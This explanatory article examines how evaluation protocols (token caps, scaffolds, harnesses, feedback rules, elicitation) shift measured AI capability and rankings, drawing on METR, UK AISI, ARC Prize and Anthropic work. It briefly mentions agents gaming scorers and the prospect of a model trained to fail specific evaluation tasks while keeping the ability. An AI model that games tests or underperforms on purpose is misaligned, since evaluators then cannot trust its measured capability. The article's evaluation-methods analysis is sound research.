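# How the Schedule and Protocol of an Evaluation Change Measured AI Capability

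## What an evaluation protocol is and how it enters the score

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Developers run evaluations to compare models and to decide which safeguards a model needs, and outside testers, including some government institutes, run their own. Early tests of language models were mostly lists of questions, each with one answer to grade. In many newer tests, the system has to do a job that takes many steps, such as repairing a program, training a classifier or breaking into a practice network. Its score depends on how long it may work, which tools it has, how many answers it may submit and what it learns between submissions. Two laboratories can therefore test the same model on the same jobs without error and publish different scores because they set these conditions differently.

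### How an agent evaluation runs

A language model takes in and produces text in units called tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself, so the evaluator connects it to a *scaffold* (also called a harness). This software carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results as new text, and repeats the loop. The model and scaffold together make an *agent*. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold working together.

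The agent also needs a *task*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, designs its software tests. Each task consists of instructions, a field for the solution, and a scorer, which is a function that determines success or failure.

The evaluator starts the agent in an *environment*, usually an isolated computer that holds the files for the task. The model writes a command, and the scaffold executes it and returns the output to the model, which writes the next command. The run ends when the agent submits an answer or exhausts its *token budget*, the maximum number of tokens it may use. Then the scorer checks the result. One complete run is a *trajectory*. Anthropic distinguishes the record of the run from its outcome. For example, an agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome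 is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Much of what matters in a protocol is in details that are easy to miss, such as which tokens count toward the budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts all the tokens that go into and come out of the model, while *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts only the tokens of its reasoning and answers. An agent's model rereads its own history at every call, so a budget of a million output tokens allows much more work than a budget of a million input and output tokens combined. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context limit. To continue a run past that limit, the scaffold must use *compaction*, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary, or something like it.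 McFadyen and colleagues trigger compaction at 130,000 tokens. Without such a method, an agent may be unable to use a budget of many millions of tokens.

The same team compares two feedback rules. Under the first, the agent learns only that its answer has been saved. Under the second, *oracle feedback*, it learns after each submission whether the answer was correct, and the run stops at the first correct answer.

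Model output varies from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task and need a rule for combining the results. The measure *pass@k* is the share of tasks solved by at least one of *k* independent attempts, while *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task has about a 42% chance of passing three in a row. By the same arithmetic, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, so its score depends heavily on which rule evaluators use.

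Evaluators usually tune their setup before the scored runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements, describes how staff try a new model on a small development set, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then launch six independent runs for each task in a larger test set, under a token limit and a time limit. Afterwards they look for runs that gamed the scorer and check whether the model had enough tokens. The tuning is a form of *elicitation*, the effort to bring out what a model can do through prompts, tools, scaffolds, larger budgets or further training. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a measured score and the score that better elicitation would have reached. Nobody can observe this gap directly, because the better elicitation hasn't been tried yet.

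### Protocol, schedule and ramp

Together, these rules make up the *protocol*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word for the full set of procedures in an evaluation, from wording the prompts to scoring the outputs. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. METR's protocol, for example, includes six runs per task, a chosen scaffold, two limits and an automatic scorer.

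The *schedule* is the part of a protocol that sets when, and in what order, the system faces different levels of difficulty and receives information or budget. The two feedback rules above are different schedules for the same information. The agent learns whether its submission was correct after every attempt under one rule and never under the other.

The *ramp* is the rate at which difficulty or load rises during a test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists five sample tasks that take a skilled human 3 seconds, 1 minute, 9 minutes, 56 minutes and 8 hours. An agent given them in that order would face a steep ramp, with each task six to twenty times as long as the one before. The ramp would be gentler if each task were only twice as long as the one before.

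In an *incremental design*, difficulty, information or budget increases in steps until the system fails or the test ends. *The Last Ones*, a simulated network attack that McFadyen and colleagues include, is close to this design. The agent works through 32 milestones towards a final objective, and its score is the share of milestones it completes.

A *sustained-load design* holds difficulty roughly constant and measures how long performance lasts. METR answers a reader's question about whether solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row would be a 1,000-hour task. It says no, because many people or copies of an AI could split the problems between them. That is right for METR's purpose of grading difficulty. But if a single agent must solve all 1,000 in one trajectory, the test becomes a sustained-load design. The agent's history grows and is compacted repeatedly, and the evaluator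 can see at which problem accuracy begins to drop. METR's own suite can't measure this. Its tasks run from easy to hard, but every run begins afresh, so no agent reaches the eight-hour task with a context already full of earlier work. Exercise physiologists similarly distinguish a load that increases until the athlete stops from one that stays level.

### The score as a function

Yang and colleagues put the dependence on the protocol into a formula. What a test measures, they write, is

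$$A(\mathcal{M}, \pi;\ D, I, E, H, B),$$

the expected rate of final success, where

- $\mathcal{M}$ is the model;
- $\pi$ is the procedure for spending computation, for instance answering once, drawing several answers and picking one, or answering and then revising;
- $D$ is the distribution from which the tasks come;
- $I$ is the information visible to the solver, such as worked examples or test results;
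- $E$ is the environment;
- $H$ is the harness, or scaffold;
- $B$ is the budget.

Their $\pi$ is narrower than "protocol" in the International Network's sense, which takes in $I$, $E$, $H$ and $B$ as well. The budget enters as a ceiling. If a run makes model calls $c_1, \ldots, c_T$ and $\tau(c_t)$ is the number of tokens that call $t$ produces, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tau(c_t) \le m_\pi B_d .$$

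Here $B_d$ is the token allowance for a single attempt in domain $d$ (131,072 tokens for a mathematics or programming problem, 393,216 for an agent episode), and $m_\pi$ is a multiplier of one, two or four that depends on the procedure. The resulting budget caps token use but does not equalise it, since a run may stop early.

The measured rate estimates $A$ for the stated configuration, and Yang and colleagues state that it is not an intrinsic property of the model. A difference between two models' scores can therefore be attributed to the models only if the other six arguments of $A$ match. If one developer reports a score with a larger $B$ and a better $H$ than its rival, the difference combines the effects of the model, $B$ and $H$, and no statistical analysis of the two total scores can separate them.

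One ingredient is missing from the list, because Yang and colleagues hold it fixed: the scoring rule. Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, write it in. For a model $m$, a question $x$ with reference answer $y$, and a protocol $\pi$, they define expected correctness as

$$c_m(x, y; \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p_m(\cdot \mid x, \pi)}\,[h(r, y)],$$

where $r$ is the response that the model happens to produce and $h$ is the scorer, which maps a response to a number between 0 and 1. They then define a model's capability as the average of $c_m$ over tasks and also over a distribution of reasonable protocols. An ordinary leaderboard, on this account, shows the slice at one protocol $\pi_0$. The definition is tidy, but somebody still has to decide which protocols are reasonable and how much weight each deserves.

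### Ten tasks and three caps

An invented example shows how the budget affects the score. One agent attempts ten tasks, once each. With no cap, it would spend between 0.2 and 40 million tokens on a task before submitting, and eight of its ten submissions would be correct. The evaluator counts an interrupted run as a failure. The human times in the second column are used only later.

| Task | Human time | Tokens before submission (millions) | Cap 1 million | Cap 10 million | Cap 50 million |
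|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 min | 0.2 | solved | solved | solved |
| B | 4 min | 0.4 | solved | solved | solved |
| C | 8 min | 0.9 | solved | solved | solved |
| D | 16 min | 2 | cut off | solved | solved |
| E | 32 min | 3 | cut off | wrong answer | wrong answer |
| F | 1.1 h | 5 | cut off | solved | solved |
| G | 2.1 h | 9 | cut off | solved | solved |
| H | 4.3 h | 14 | cut off | cut off | solved |
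| I | 8.5 h | 25 | cut off | cut off | wrong answer |
| J | 17 h | 40 | cut off | cut off | solved |
| **Score** | | | **30%** | **60%** | **80%** |

The model and the scaffold are the same in all three columns. Tasks D, F, G, H and J fail only where the token cap ends the run too soon. Tasks E and I fail because the system submits a wrong answer before reaching the cap.

With a low cap, the evaluator cannot tell which interrupted runs would have succeeded under a higher one. At 1 million, seven runs are interrupted, and the record doesn't show that E and I would fail anyway, so the score without a cap could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. At 10 million, E has failed and three runs remain undecided, which narrows the range to between 60% and 90%. Every run ends in a submission only at 50 million. Reporting only "30%" omits the most informative part of the result, which is that the other 70%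 of runs were all interrupted.

Plotting the three scores against the cap gives a rough *capability curve*, a graph of success rate against *test-time compute*, the computation a model uses while working on a task. The curve is flat at 80% above 40 million tokens, but this flat part, or *plateau*, applies only to this protocol. The system might solve task E with a better scaffold or a second submission, so its failure there does not prove a limit in the model.

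In real runs, the same agent may need 3 million tokens on one attempt and 12 million on the next, and an agent that knows its budget may hurry. Evaluators also choose how to grade interrupted runs. Yang and colleagues grade whatever state the agent leaves, even when a resource limit stopped it. Under their rule, an agent that had repaired the program and was still checking its work at the cutoff would pass.

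### How a time horizon is fitted

A percentage score depends on the mix of tasks, so adding easy ones raises it. Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed a measure in more familiar units, the *time horizon*. It is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Human professionals first attempt the tasks against the clock, and the evaluators take the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where too few humans succeed, an expert's estimate stands in. Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. If a scorer returns a grade on a scale, the evaluators turn it into pass or fail at a threshold that represents human performance. They sort the tasks by human time and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 on short tasks towards 0 on long ones:

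$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}} .$$

Here $t$ is the task's human time, and the fit finds $h$ and $\beta$ for each agent. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as $t$ grows. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon more generally. If an agent's success rate $p(t)$ on tasks of human time $t$ falls as $t$ grows, its horizon at success rate $q$ is $p^{-1}(q)$, the task length at which its success rate is $q$.

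The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Since $\sigma(x) = 0.8$ when $x = \ln 4$, it equals $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$ with natural logarithms. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes if $\beta = 1$, but under 4 minutes if $\beta = 0.5$. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ fourfold in the length of task they complete 80% of the time.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works unattended, and the time the AI takes is not used in the fit. The protocol affects the horizon by affecting the successes and failures to which the curve is fitted. Suppose an evaluator fits curves to the ten invented tasks. With a cap of 1 million tokens, the curve crosses 50% between 8 and 16 minutes. With a cap of 10 million, it crosses at about an hour and a half. With a cap of 50 million, it is still near 60% at the 17-hour task, the longest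 in the suite, so the evaluator can only extrapolate the crossing. The example exaggerates the effect because its token needs rise in perfect step with human time. METR checks whether a model had enough tokens, which guards against the low readings, and warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Four views

Evaluators disagree about how to handle a score that changes with the protocol. Some would hold every model to a single standard protocol, so that a gap between scores reflects the models. Others would adapt prompts, tools and budget to each model until it performs near its best, because weak elicitation can lead evaluators to wrongly conclude that a system can't do a task, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Declare and Justify*. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs sweeps over a range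 of budgets, would report the whole capability curve. Still others would keep the load constant and measure how long an agent's performance holds.

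## The case for one standard protocol

If a gap between two scores reflects the models only when the rest of the protocol matches, the simplest remedy is to fix the protocol in advance and use it for every model. An evaluator who adapts the protocol to each model has to decide how hard to try on each one, and a company may well try harder on its own models. Scores from 2023 and 2026 can likewise be compared only if the test has stayed the same.

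The strongest case for one standard protocol assumes only that the protocol raises or lowers every model's score by about the same amount. If it does, the protocol can rank models correctly without bringing out the best in any of them, just as a ruler that reads two centimetres short for everybody still ranks people correctly by height.

Agent testing had little of this discipline until recently. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, reviewed earlier results on nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of the models on their list with the same scaffold. They built common software that runs any scaffold on any of the benchmarks and records every model call, and tried it out with 21,730 runs of nine models, at a cost of about $40,000. They also found differences that few people would think to control. Some providers changed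 a model's weights without notice while keeping the same address, and services that resell access could supply differently compressed versions of a model under one name. One scaffold for an airline customer-service test leaked test data, which the team learned from the logs after paying for the runs, and they threw the results out.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests of general reasoning, applies the standard-protocol rule strictly. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. Every company's models play through the same minimal interface, which ARC Prize calls the Standard harness. Between moves, a model keeps only the notes it has written.

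In September 2026 the foundation also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a Provider Adapter harness. This software preserves the model's private reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read, between requests, and it uses compaction when a conversation grows long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the Semi-Private set of games, for each setting of how much the model reasons before it acts:

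| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", its score on the Adapter was 34 points higher than its best Standard score. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that it solved with both harnesses, the Adapter runs took less than a third of the time and used 49% fewer tokens. Each effort setting cost roughly $17,000 to $23,000 to run on the Adapter, against $26,000 to $50,000 on the Standard harness.

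ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every provider's model the same interface. That interface supplies all the information a player needs to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to remember. The foundation thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under these conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter to learn how well a model does with the memory features its own developer designed. It now publishes both figures, clearly labelled.

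The press coverage of Astra shows why the rule is needed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% was widely reported alongside the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison mixed a change of model with a change of harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch story. On the Standard harness alone, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

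OpenAI had already criticized the Standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, and Sol could no longer see its early moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. Those settings match how OpenAI trains its models and runs them in its products.

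OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its explanation is specific, and ARC Prize's later result for Astra fits it. The objection challenges the condition on which the standard view rests, because an identical interface may hurt a model that learned to rely on retained reasoning far more than one that learned to write itself good notes. Neither page shows whether this happens, since both give the comparison only for OpenAI's models. The Standard harness does have one practical advantage, because every Adapter score is above 96%, which leaves hardly any room to tell a better model from Astra.

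### METR's scaffolds and its change of platform

METR standardises less tightly. It holds the tasks, the number of runs and the scoring constant, but uses one of two general scaffolds for most of its time horizon measurements. ReAct is a simple loop where the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, an adviser agent suggests a strategy before every action, several agents propose actions in parallel, others rate them, and only the highest-rated action is carried out.

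In February 2026 METR tested a common suspicion among readers, that these general scaffolds understate what models can do, and found no clear support for it in two models. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so it added Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex. Claude Code and Codex are commercial coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI have each tuned to their own models. METR then redrew its data at random many times and compared the horizons in each sample (a method called the bootstrap). Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is about even. Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant.

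Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million. The curve for Claude Code did not flatten as clearly as METR wanted, so METR repeated the run with 32 million tokens, which barely changed the horizon. The commercial products may have gained so little because people normally work alongside them, whereas METR's agents work alone. In the logs, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR admits that its adaptations of both products were rough and that the specialised GPT-5-Codex model might make better use of Codex, but it doubts that the gain would exceed a factor of two.

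This check is coarse. METR estimates Opus 4.5's horizon on its current suite at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. A comparison this noisy can rule out a very large advantage for Claude Code, but it could easily miss a gain of 20% or 30%.

A standard protocol also has to be replaced as it ages, and this can change the measured gaps between models. In January 2026 METR moved from Vivaria, its in-house testing platform, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the same tasks on both platforms. The models ranked in the same order, as the standard view predicts, but the gaps between them changed. The 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 122 minutes on Vivaria and 164 on Inspect. Sonnet's lead over o3 grew from a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. The confidence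 intervals are wide, but in a test that paired scores task by task, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better on Vivaria. METR suspects that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts.

METR enlarged its task suite at the same time, from 170 tasks to 228, because the old suite had too few hard tasks for the newest models. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly because of the new tasks and chance. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the old ones. Comparisons across years therefore have to allow for some unavoidable changes, and the old and new protocols can be linked only through models that are still available to run on both.

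### How much scaffolds and machines move a score

METR's check found little difference between scaffolds, but an experiment on GAIA found a lot. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered hypotheses in advance and ran five models with three scaffolds, three times on each of 139 questions from the two easier levels. The scaffolds were ReAct, a planner-actor-rater design in which one role plans, another acts and a third reviews, and a planner-then-executor design that writes a full plan before using any tool.

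Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the Level 2 questions rose from 56% with ReAct to 84% with planner-actor-rater, which is the study's headline gap of 28 points within a single model. That figure excludes attempts interrupted by a software fault. If Starace had counted them as failures, the gap would be 14 points. The fault occurred after compaction had removed earlier web addresses from the agent's history, so it probably affected long runs and hard questions more often, and excluding those runs may inflate the planner-actor-rater score. ReAct also had a full web browser instead of the search tool used by the other two scaffolds, and it had no text editor, so the 28-point gap reflects differences in both the loop and the tools.

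The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's scores on them differed by about one point. But Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 26 points on Level 2 (20 if the interrupted attempts count as failures) when it moved from planner-actor-rater to planner-then-executor, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 11. Changing the scaffold can therefore shift a model's score by more than ten points even when the tools are the same. Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on their scaffold, but the Level 2 results contradicted this. All the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so the effects may differ in size under normal use.

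Even with the scaffold fixed, the computer the agent works on can change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's servers killed a run as soon as it exceeded that amount, whereas the leaderboard's provider allowed brief excesses.

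Anthropic then ran one Claude model with one scaffold under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no cap. Up to the threefold setting, the success rate changed only within noise, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources were helping the agent solve tasks. The total gain from strict enforcement to no cap was 6 points. On SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software, five times the memory added 1.54 points.

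In one statistical task in Terminal-Bench, some models begin by installing many standard data-analysis packages, and under a tight memory limit the run fails before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The memory setting therefore favours one approach or the other, regardless of which model is better at statistics. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points until the settings for both models are documented and matched.

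Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0 they ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that don't affect the scores, including a flat eight hours per task. They also number releases by how a change affects old results. An increase in the first digit means the models must be run again, an increase in the second means the old runs need only be regraded, and an increase in the third means the old scores remain valid. This is a workable way to standardise a test that keeps changing, because readers can tell from the version number which scores can be compared.

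### When a fixed protocol changes the ranking

Differences of this size do no harm to a ranking if they are the same for every model. Write the score of model $m$ with scaffold $a$ as

$$s_{ma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_a + \gamma_{ma},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the model's own contribution, $\beta_a$ is the scaffold's, and $\gamma_{ma}$ is the *interaction*, the extra amount by which this scaffold suits this model. The gap between models $P$ and $Q$ with scaffold $a$ is then

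$$s_{Pa} - s_{Qa} = (\alpha_P - \alpha_Q) + (\gamma_{Pa} - \gamma_{Qa}).$$

The term $\beta_a$ has cancelled. A scaffold that is poor for everyone does no damage to the comparison, and this is the ruler that reads short. The interaction terms stay, and if they are large enough they decide who wins. An invented example:

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50% | 55% | +5 |
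| Model Q | 40% | 65% | +25 |
| P minus Q | +10 | −10 | |

An evaluator who standardises on scaffold A reports that model P leads by 10 points, and one who standardises on scaffold B reports that model Q leads by 10. Both held everything but the model fixed, and neither made an error. Both models score higher with scaffold B, so the average scores don't show that the ranking depends on the scaffold.

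Such reversals occur in real data. On GAIA Level 2, whether GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks higher depends on which of Starace's two structured scaffolds the evaluator uses. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides another case. Its agents read the source code of a real program and must construct an input that makes the program take a particular branch, using a tool that reports how close each attempt comes. The same models ran with Claude Code and with Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold.

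| Test | Model | One scaffold | Another scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 2 | | *Planner-actor-rater* | *Planner-then-executor* |
| | GPT-5.5 | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| SWE-Test | | *Claude Code* | *Terminus 2* |
| | GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% |

Either reversal could disappear in a rerun. On GAIA, the two models' confidence intervals overlap with both scaffolds. In SWE-Test, each agent tried each of 60 tasks once, so GLM-5.2's lead with Claude Code is four tasks and its deficit with Terminus 2 is about six. The evidence that scaffold effects differ between models is stronger than the evidence for any particular reversal. Starace's test rejects equal scaffold effects across the five models (p < 0.0001), with or without the interrupted runs. His results also include a larger reversal on Level 2, where Gemini 3.1 Pro leads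 Opus 4.7 by 14 points with ReAct and Opus leads by about 9 with planner-actor-rater, but only if the interrupted runs are excluded.

Shi and colleagues conclude that "rankings must hold the scaffold fixed". This is sound advice, since their scaffold effects are often larger than the gaps between models. Kimi-K2.6 passed 35.0% of the tasks with Claude Code, 16.7% with its own developer's Kimi Code and 3.7% with Terminus 2. But their figures for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro show that evaluators still have to choose which scaffold to hold fixed, and that this choice may determine which model ranks first.

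Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how common the problem is. They took 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which by then covered 54 models (counting each reasoning setting separately) and 13 scaffolds, and added 13 benchmarks from a second collection. Their method splits the variation in results into parts that belong to models, tasks, scaffolds and the interactions among them. From these parts they compute an *inter-scaffold reliability*, which is high when two scaffolds drawn at random would rank the models alike:

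$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n + \sigma_{MA}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n} .$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ the variance from models suiting particular tasks, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, $\sigma_e^2$ the remaining variance, and $n$ the number of tasks. The estimates range from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another. At 0.852, changing the scaffold hardly changes the order of the models, while at 0.151 the order with one scaffold barely predicts the order with another.

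Longer tests don't cure this. As $n$ grows, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of scaffolds. If models differ from one another exactly as much as they differ in their fit to scaffolds, a test with one scaffold can never exceed 0.5, however many tasks it has. With the scaffolds actually on the leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues calculate that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. They also find that rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, are highly reliable, between 0.94 and 0.99. A fixed protocol thus gives a dependable answer to a buyer who will use exactly that combination, and a much shakier one to somebody who wants to know which model is better. The leaderboard has only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, though,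 and many combinations are missing, so the interaction estimates are themselves uncertain.

Some results favour the standard view. Five models kept the same order when METR changed platforms. Starace cites Ndzomga (2026), which covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. In that study, changing the scaffold made predictions of absolute scores unreliable but left the rank order stable. In Starace's data, Haiku comes last with all three scaffolds at both levels. Large differences in ability mostly persist when the scaffold changes, and reversals occur mainly among models that are close. Unfortunately, models are usually close at the top of a leaderboard, which is the part people read.

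### A second scaffold as a check

Defenders of a standard protocol can answer much of this criticism without abandoning the protocol. Starace points out that running even one alternative scaffold shows whether a headline number is fragile. Adding a second scaffold to the standard changes $n_a$ from 1 to 2, which halves the interaction term in the formula of Hardy and colleagues. When the variance between models equals the variance in their fit to scaffolds, this raises the ceiling on reliability from 0.5 to 0.67.

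The cost is modest compared with what laboratories already spend. Kapoor and colleagues' runs cost under $2 each on average. ARC Prize paid about $19,000 for Astra's best run on the Provider Adapter, less than for any Astra run on the Standard harness. Staff time may be the larger expense. METR had to patch both commercial scaffolds, read transcripts of surprising failures and rescore correct answers that the grader rejected over stray spaces and line breaks.

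The second scaffold has to differ meaningfully from the first. Codex is basically a simple loop like ReAct, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence than agreement between ReAct and a scaffold with separate planning and rating. Every model in the comparison also has to run with both scaffolds. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. An evaluator who tried the second scaffold on only one of them would learn whether that model's score changes, but not whether the ranking reverses. If it does, as it did for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on GAIA, the evaluator can publish both orders and call the models too close to rank.

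## The case for seeking the most a system can do

Safety evaluators want to know whether a model can already help somebody build a weapon or break into a company's network, because the answer determines which safeguards the model needs before release. If a small evaluation budget lowers every model's score by 15 points, the models keep the same ranking, but the decision about safeguards may be wrong.

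Underestimating a model's capability is also more dangerous than overestimating it. An overestimate makes a developer spend money on safeguards that the model doesn't need yet, but an underestimate can lead the developer to release a dangerous model, and somebody else may then find the prompt or tool that the tester missed. Safety evaluators therefore want an upper estimate of what the model can do. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most AI risk evaluations currently lean towards underestimating the worst case.

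METR (2024) gave three reasons to expect that others will get more from a model than its tester did. First, anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can *fine-tune* it, or train it further on new examples. Thieves could do this, and so could anybody if the developer publishes the weights. Second, even without the weights, many users will try many prompts and tools. Third, the developer might have cheated by training the model to fail the specific tasks in the evaluation while it kept most of the relevant ability. This is harder to do when the evaluator actively works on the model.

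Write $s$ for the measured score, $g$ for the elicitation gap, and $T$ for the score above which a developer must add safeguards. What matters for safety is whether

$$s + g \ge T,$$

and nobody knows $g$. An evaluator can shrink $g$ by putting more work into elicitation, or can choose a *safety margin* $m$ and treat the model as dangerous whenever $s + m \ge T$. The margin protects people only if $m \ge g$. Suppose the threshold is 50%, the score is 38% and the margin is 8 points. The model passes at 46%, but if the true gap is 20 points it should have failed.

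### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

Until recently, elicitation was an informal practice, and teams at UK AISI used different methods. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how it standardised the work in a checklist. AISI did this because, by its account of the research, elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times the compute.

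The researchers begin with a baseline, a plain setup that later versions have to beat. Without one, they can't tell whether a clever prompt helped or the model would have solved the task anyway. They also decide what kind of analysis they will do and run a small pilot study.

Evaluators then have to keep the tasks they tune on separate from the tasks they report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, referring to AISI's protocol, suggests splitting the tasks into three sets with no overlap. Evaluators explore by hand on two to five items, tune prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items, and run the final configuration on the remaining 20–30%, which they should not look at beforehand.

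Researchers then look for a better setup. AISI's checklist covers finding and fixing glaring failures, checking that the agent uses its tools properly, and working through prompting techniques that could help, such as asking the model to reason step by step. Researchers can also give the model a command line, draw several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. They report both failed and successful attempts so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

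AISI also uses these experiments to model attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A well-funded group can run a dozen copies of a model in a custom scaffold for a week, but a criminal with a chat subscription can't. Evaluators can then ask how much a particular kind of actor could get out of a system, which is more manageable than asking for the most the system can do. AISI admits that parts of elicitation remain intuitive, and it treats its advice on those parts as norms that will change. Its checklist makes the search orderly but doesn't guarantee that evaluators will find everything the system can do.

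### METR's 2024 guidance and its measurements

METR had published guidance on the same problem in March 2024, with a more explicit rule for when to stop. An evaluator reads the failed runs and sorts the failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix every one | Fix and rerun, patch, or count the run as a success |
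| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix by training or better scaffolding | Leave as a failure |
| Trade-off | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix, or decide to patch | Leave as a failure, or patch if so decided |

The evaluator keeps improving the agent on the development tasks until no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has worked on every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five most important is enough. METR counts ethical refusals as spurious because a small amount of fine-tuning is likely to remove them.

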